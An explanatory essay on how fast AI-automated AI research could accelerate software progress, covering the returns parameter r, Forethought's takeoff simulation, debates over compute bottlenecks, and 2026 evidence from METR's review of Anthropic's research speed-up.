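*r* is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so the time stays the same. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the research needed, and each doubling comes sooner. In the last row of the table, software would become infinitely good after eight months, so something would have to slow progress before then.

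Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research. Epoch AI used this method to estimate an r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing programs and 3.5 for SAT solvers.

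Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. But the 28% applies to inputs of a billion items. For a million items the improvement was 15% a year, which would make r about 2, and for a thousand it was 6%, which would make r slightly less than 1.

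Forethought's August 2025 simulation starts from the image recognition estimate and adjusts it five times. Software here includes anything that makes AI more useful on the same hardware. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image recognition models | 1.4 |
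| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Prompting, tools and further training add more gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns keep falling until AI automates research | 1.2 |

The result is sensitive to the first adjustment, in which Forethought doubles r. The doubling is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 alone would lower the final estimate of r to about 1.0, the tipping point. Forethought allows for this uncertainty by using a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, giving equal probability to equal ratios, which puts the chance that r is above 1 at just under 60%.

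### Forethought's simulation

The simulation holds hardware fixed and follows the level of software, S:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = L^α × C^(1−α)

R is research input, which combines cognitive labour, L, with compute for experiments, C. Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The constant a sets the overall speed.

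Forethought's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. When software doubles, labour doubles too, which raises the pace of research by a factor of 2^(0.5 × 0.6), or 1.23. But the next doubling is 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as hard. It therefore takes 1.19 ÷ 1.23, or about 97%, as long as the one before. In general, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(p × (1/r − 1)),

where p = αλ = 0.3 and r = αλ/β = 1.2.

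A 3% saving per doubling is a mild acceleration, and it doesn't last. Forethought lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Starting from 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit, measured in orders of magnitude. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress stops accelerating after about 1.8 of them and slows down over the remaining 9.2.

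The initial pace therefore matters a lot. Forethought imagines replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The equations imply that the extra copies speed up software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8-fold, and the extra speed 30^0.5, or 5.5-fold, which is about 15-fold together. Five AI researchers were also surveyed. Their direct guesses implied a 10-fold speed-up, and their guesses about separate sources of speed-up implied 28-fold. Forethought uses a range of 2- to 32-fold with a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements. It assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median the first doubling takes about 11 days.

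The results are measured in years of *total* AI progress at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Total progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These figures depend less on feedback than they seem to. Making three years of progress in one year would require software to advance six times as fast as it has recently, and making ten years of progress would require 20 times. Given Forethought's range, there is a 60% chance that the *initial* speed-up exceeds six times and a 17% chance that it exceeds 20. The feedback loop makes some simulated takeoffs faster and diminishing returns make others slower, but these effects nearly cancel out overall.

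The distance to the limit matters mainly when r starts well above 1. The next table applies Forethought's rules with an initial speed-up of 8 and p = 0.3. One order of magnitude of effective compute counts as one year of total progress.

| Distance to the limit | Progress in the first year if r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 11 | 4.3 years | 10 years |
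| 16 | 5.1 years | 15 years |

Without feedback, an eightfold speed-up would give four years of progress. So in the median case, a much larger efficiency gap in the first AGI adds little to the first year's progress. If r starts at 2.4, AI gets most of the way to the limit within a year wherever the limit is, so the size of the gap largely determines how capable AI becomes.

Hardware probably won't stay fixed, so overall progress could be faster than in these simulations. In an earlier model from Open Philanthropy, hardware and spending also grow. Its median time from AI that can automate 20% of intellectual tasks to AI that can automate all of them is about three years, and the middle 80% of its results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. In its best-guess scenario, help from AI shortens this transition from about 12 years to 5.

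### Whether experiments need more compute

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett object that automated AI research could be limited by compute, which researchers need to test their ideas. They point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. If compute drove much of that progress, a huge workforce of AI researchers would soon run short of compute.

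Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 1, as Forethought assumes, enough extra labour can always make up for fixed compute. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits the speed of progress, however many researchers there are. When labour and compute have equal weight, the limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the current speed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible software progress, relative to today |
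|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They conclude that with an elasticity this low, the loop would die out before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide. Most of these economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can often learn from small experiments, whereas a washing machine factory can't replace its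 production line with a small, cheap version.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that the number of those stays fixed. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is a good reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments set a hard limit, but it doesn't show that researchers could keep making progress if compute stopped growing. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

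*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. But the companies' largest models also grew, which made each near-frontier experiment more expensive. When the number of these experiments is used as the input instead of compute, the elasticity is −0.10, or effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

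Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the estimate that depends on that number. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise.

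Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only loop is feasible at about 50%, meaning that it would yield more than about five extra years of software progress. The inputs were a 3.5-fold yearly improvement in software, a fourfold yearly increase in hardware and a 1.6-fold increase in research labour, allowing for duplicated work. Greenblatt also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. A corrected version of the calculation is

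r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9.

Changing one input at a time can put r on either side of 1.

| Change | r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Software improves 1.6-fold a year, as Gundlach and Whitfill estimate for matching GPT-2 | 0.3 |
| Software improves 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 1.7 |
| Researchers with a tenth of the compute are only 40% slower, as those interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed | 1.4 |
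| Each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labour | 1.8 |

Whether takeoff accelerates therefore depends on how fast training efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate differ. Given this uncertainty, an even chance of acceleration is a reasonable estimate.

### Other ways the loop could be weaker

Some past gains in AI may have depended on growth in computing power. A guest article for Epoch AI found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest earlier advances. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale, so developers with fixed hardware would have missed much of it.

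Forethought cut r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for this. It based the size of the cut on two estimates for image recognition, where efficiency doubled every nine months when hardware could grow but every 16 months for a fixed level of performance. Language models may need a larger correction. If we count only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found equally useful at every scale, efficiency grew by about 9% a year, which would put r far below 1. That understates r, because a new design can also bring a large gain at the scale developers have already reached.

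Another problem is that AI may use up the easy improvements before it can automate research completely. When Forethought simulated AI's contribution building up over five years, the chance of three years' progress in one hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32%. Forethought also gave this version a higher starting r and three more orders of magnitude of room for improvement, so the rise doesn't show that early help makes takeoff more dramatic. The range of outcomes includes progress made before full automation, when people would have more time to react.

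Doublings every few days may be possible even though training a new model can take months, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. When Forethought required training time to halve whenever software progress doubled in speed, the chances were 57% and 19%, almost the same as before.

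Coordination could be a more persistent problem. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. Forethought represents this with a single exponent, λ. If λ falls as the workforce grows, simulations based on today's research teams will overstate the speed of takeoff.

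### Evidence from 2026

AI is already speeding up AI research. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu could cite only a small effect. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system had found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. A year later, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

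The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Progress across the industry has sped up less. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also doesn't show differences between skills. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering,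 which is closer to what AI research requires.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help competitors.

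Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. How close these estimates are to two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In early November, the company stated in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

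Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate that increase. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra estimates that labour is currently boosted about tenfold, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day.

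Anthropic's employees informally report a boost of about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Previous METR research also showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Measures of output have their own problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code still needs as much thinking and planning as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader suggested that the eightfold rise is less impressive than it looks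 because companies now write code to test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

At OpenAI, too, contributors to the coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI.

This evidence weakens one of Erdil and Barnett's arguments, that software libraries and coding assistants had automated much of the work of research without dramatically accelerating progress. That was reasonable when they wrote it, but Anthropic's progress has since roughly doubled in speed, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further over the next year. A doubling is still well below the fivefold ceiling implied by an elasticity of 0.7, so compute could still become the constraint that Erdil and Barnett expect.

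The speed-up also arrived before full automation. Anthropic says it does not yet have AI that can design and build its own successor. If Cotra is right that software is improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, its pace is already at the bottom of the range that Forethought assumed for AI that does *all* the research. By the time such AI exists, part of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude may be used up, and the final step to full automation may add less speed than Forethought's median of eightfold.

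Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's figure can't show whether the acceleration is compounding, because a pace that doubled in October 2025 and stayed there would give the same yearly average as one that is still rising. Because hardware also grew throughout the year, even a steadily rising pace would not prove that r is above 1 on a fixed stock of chips.
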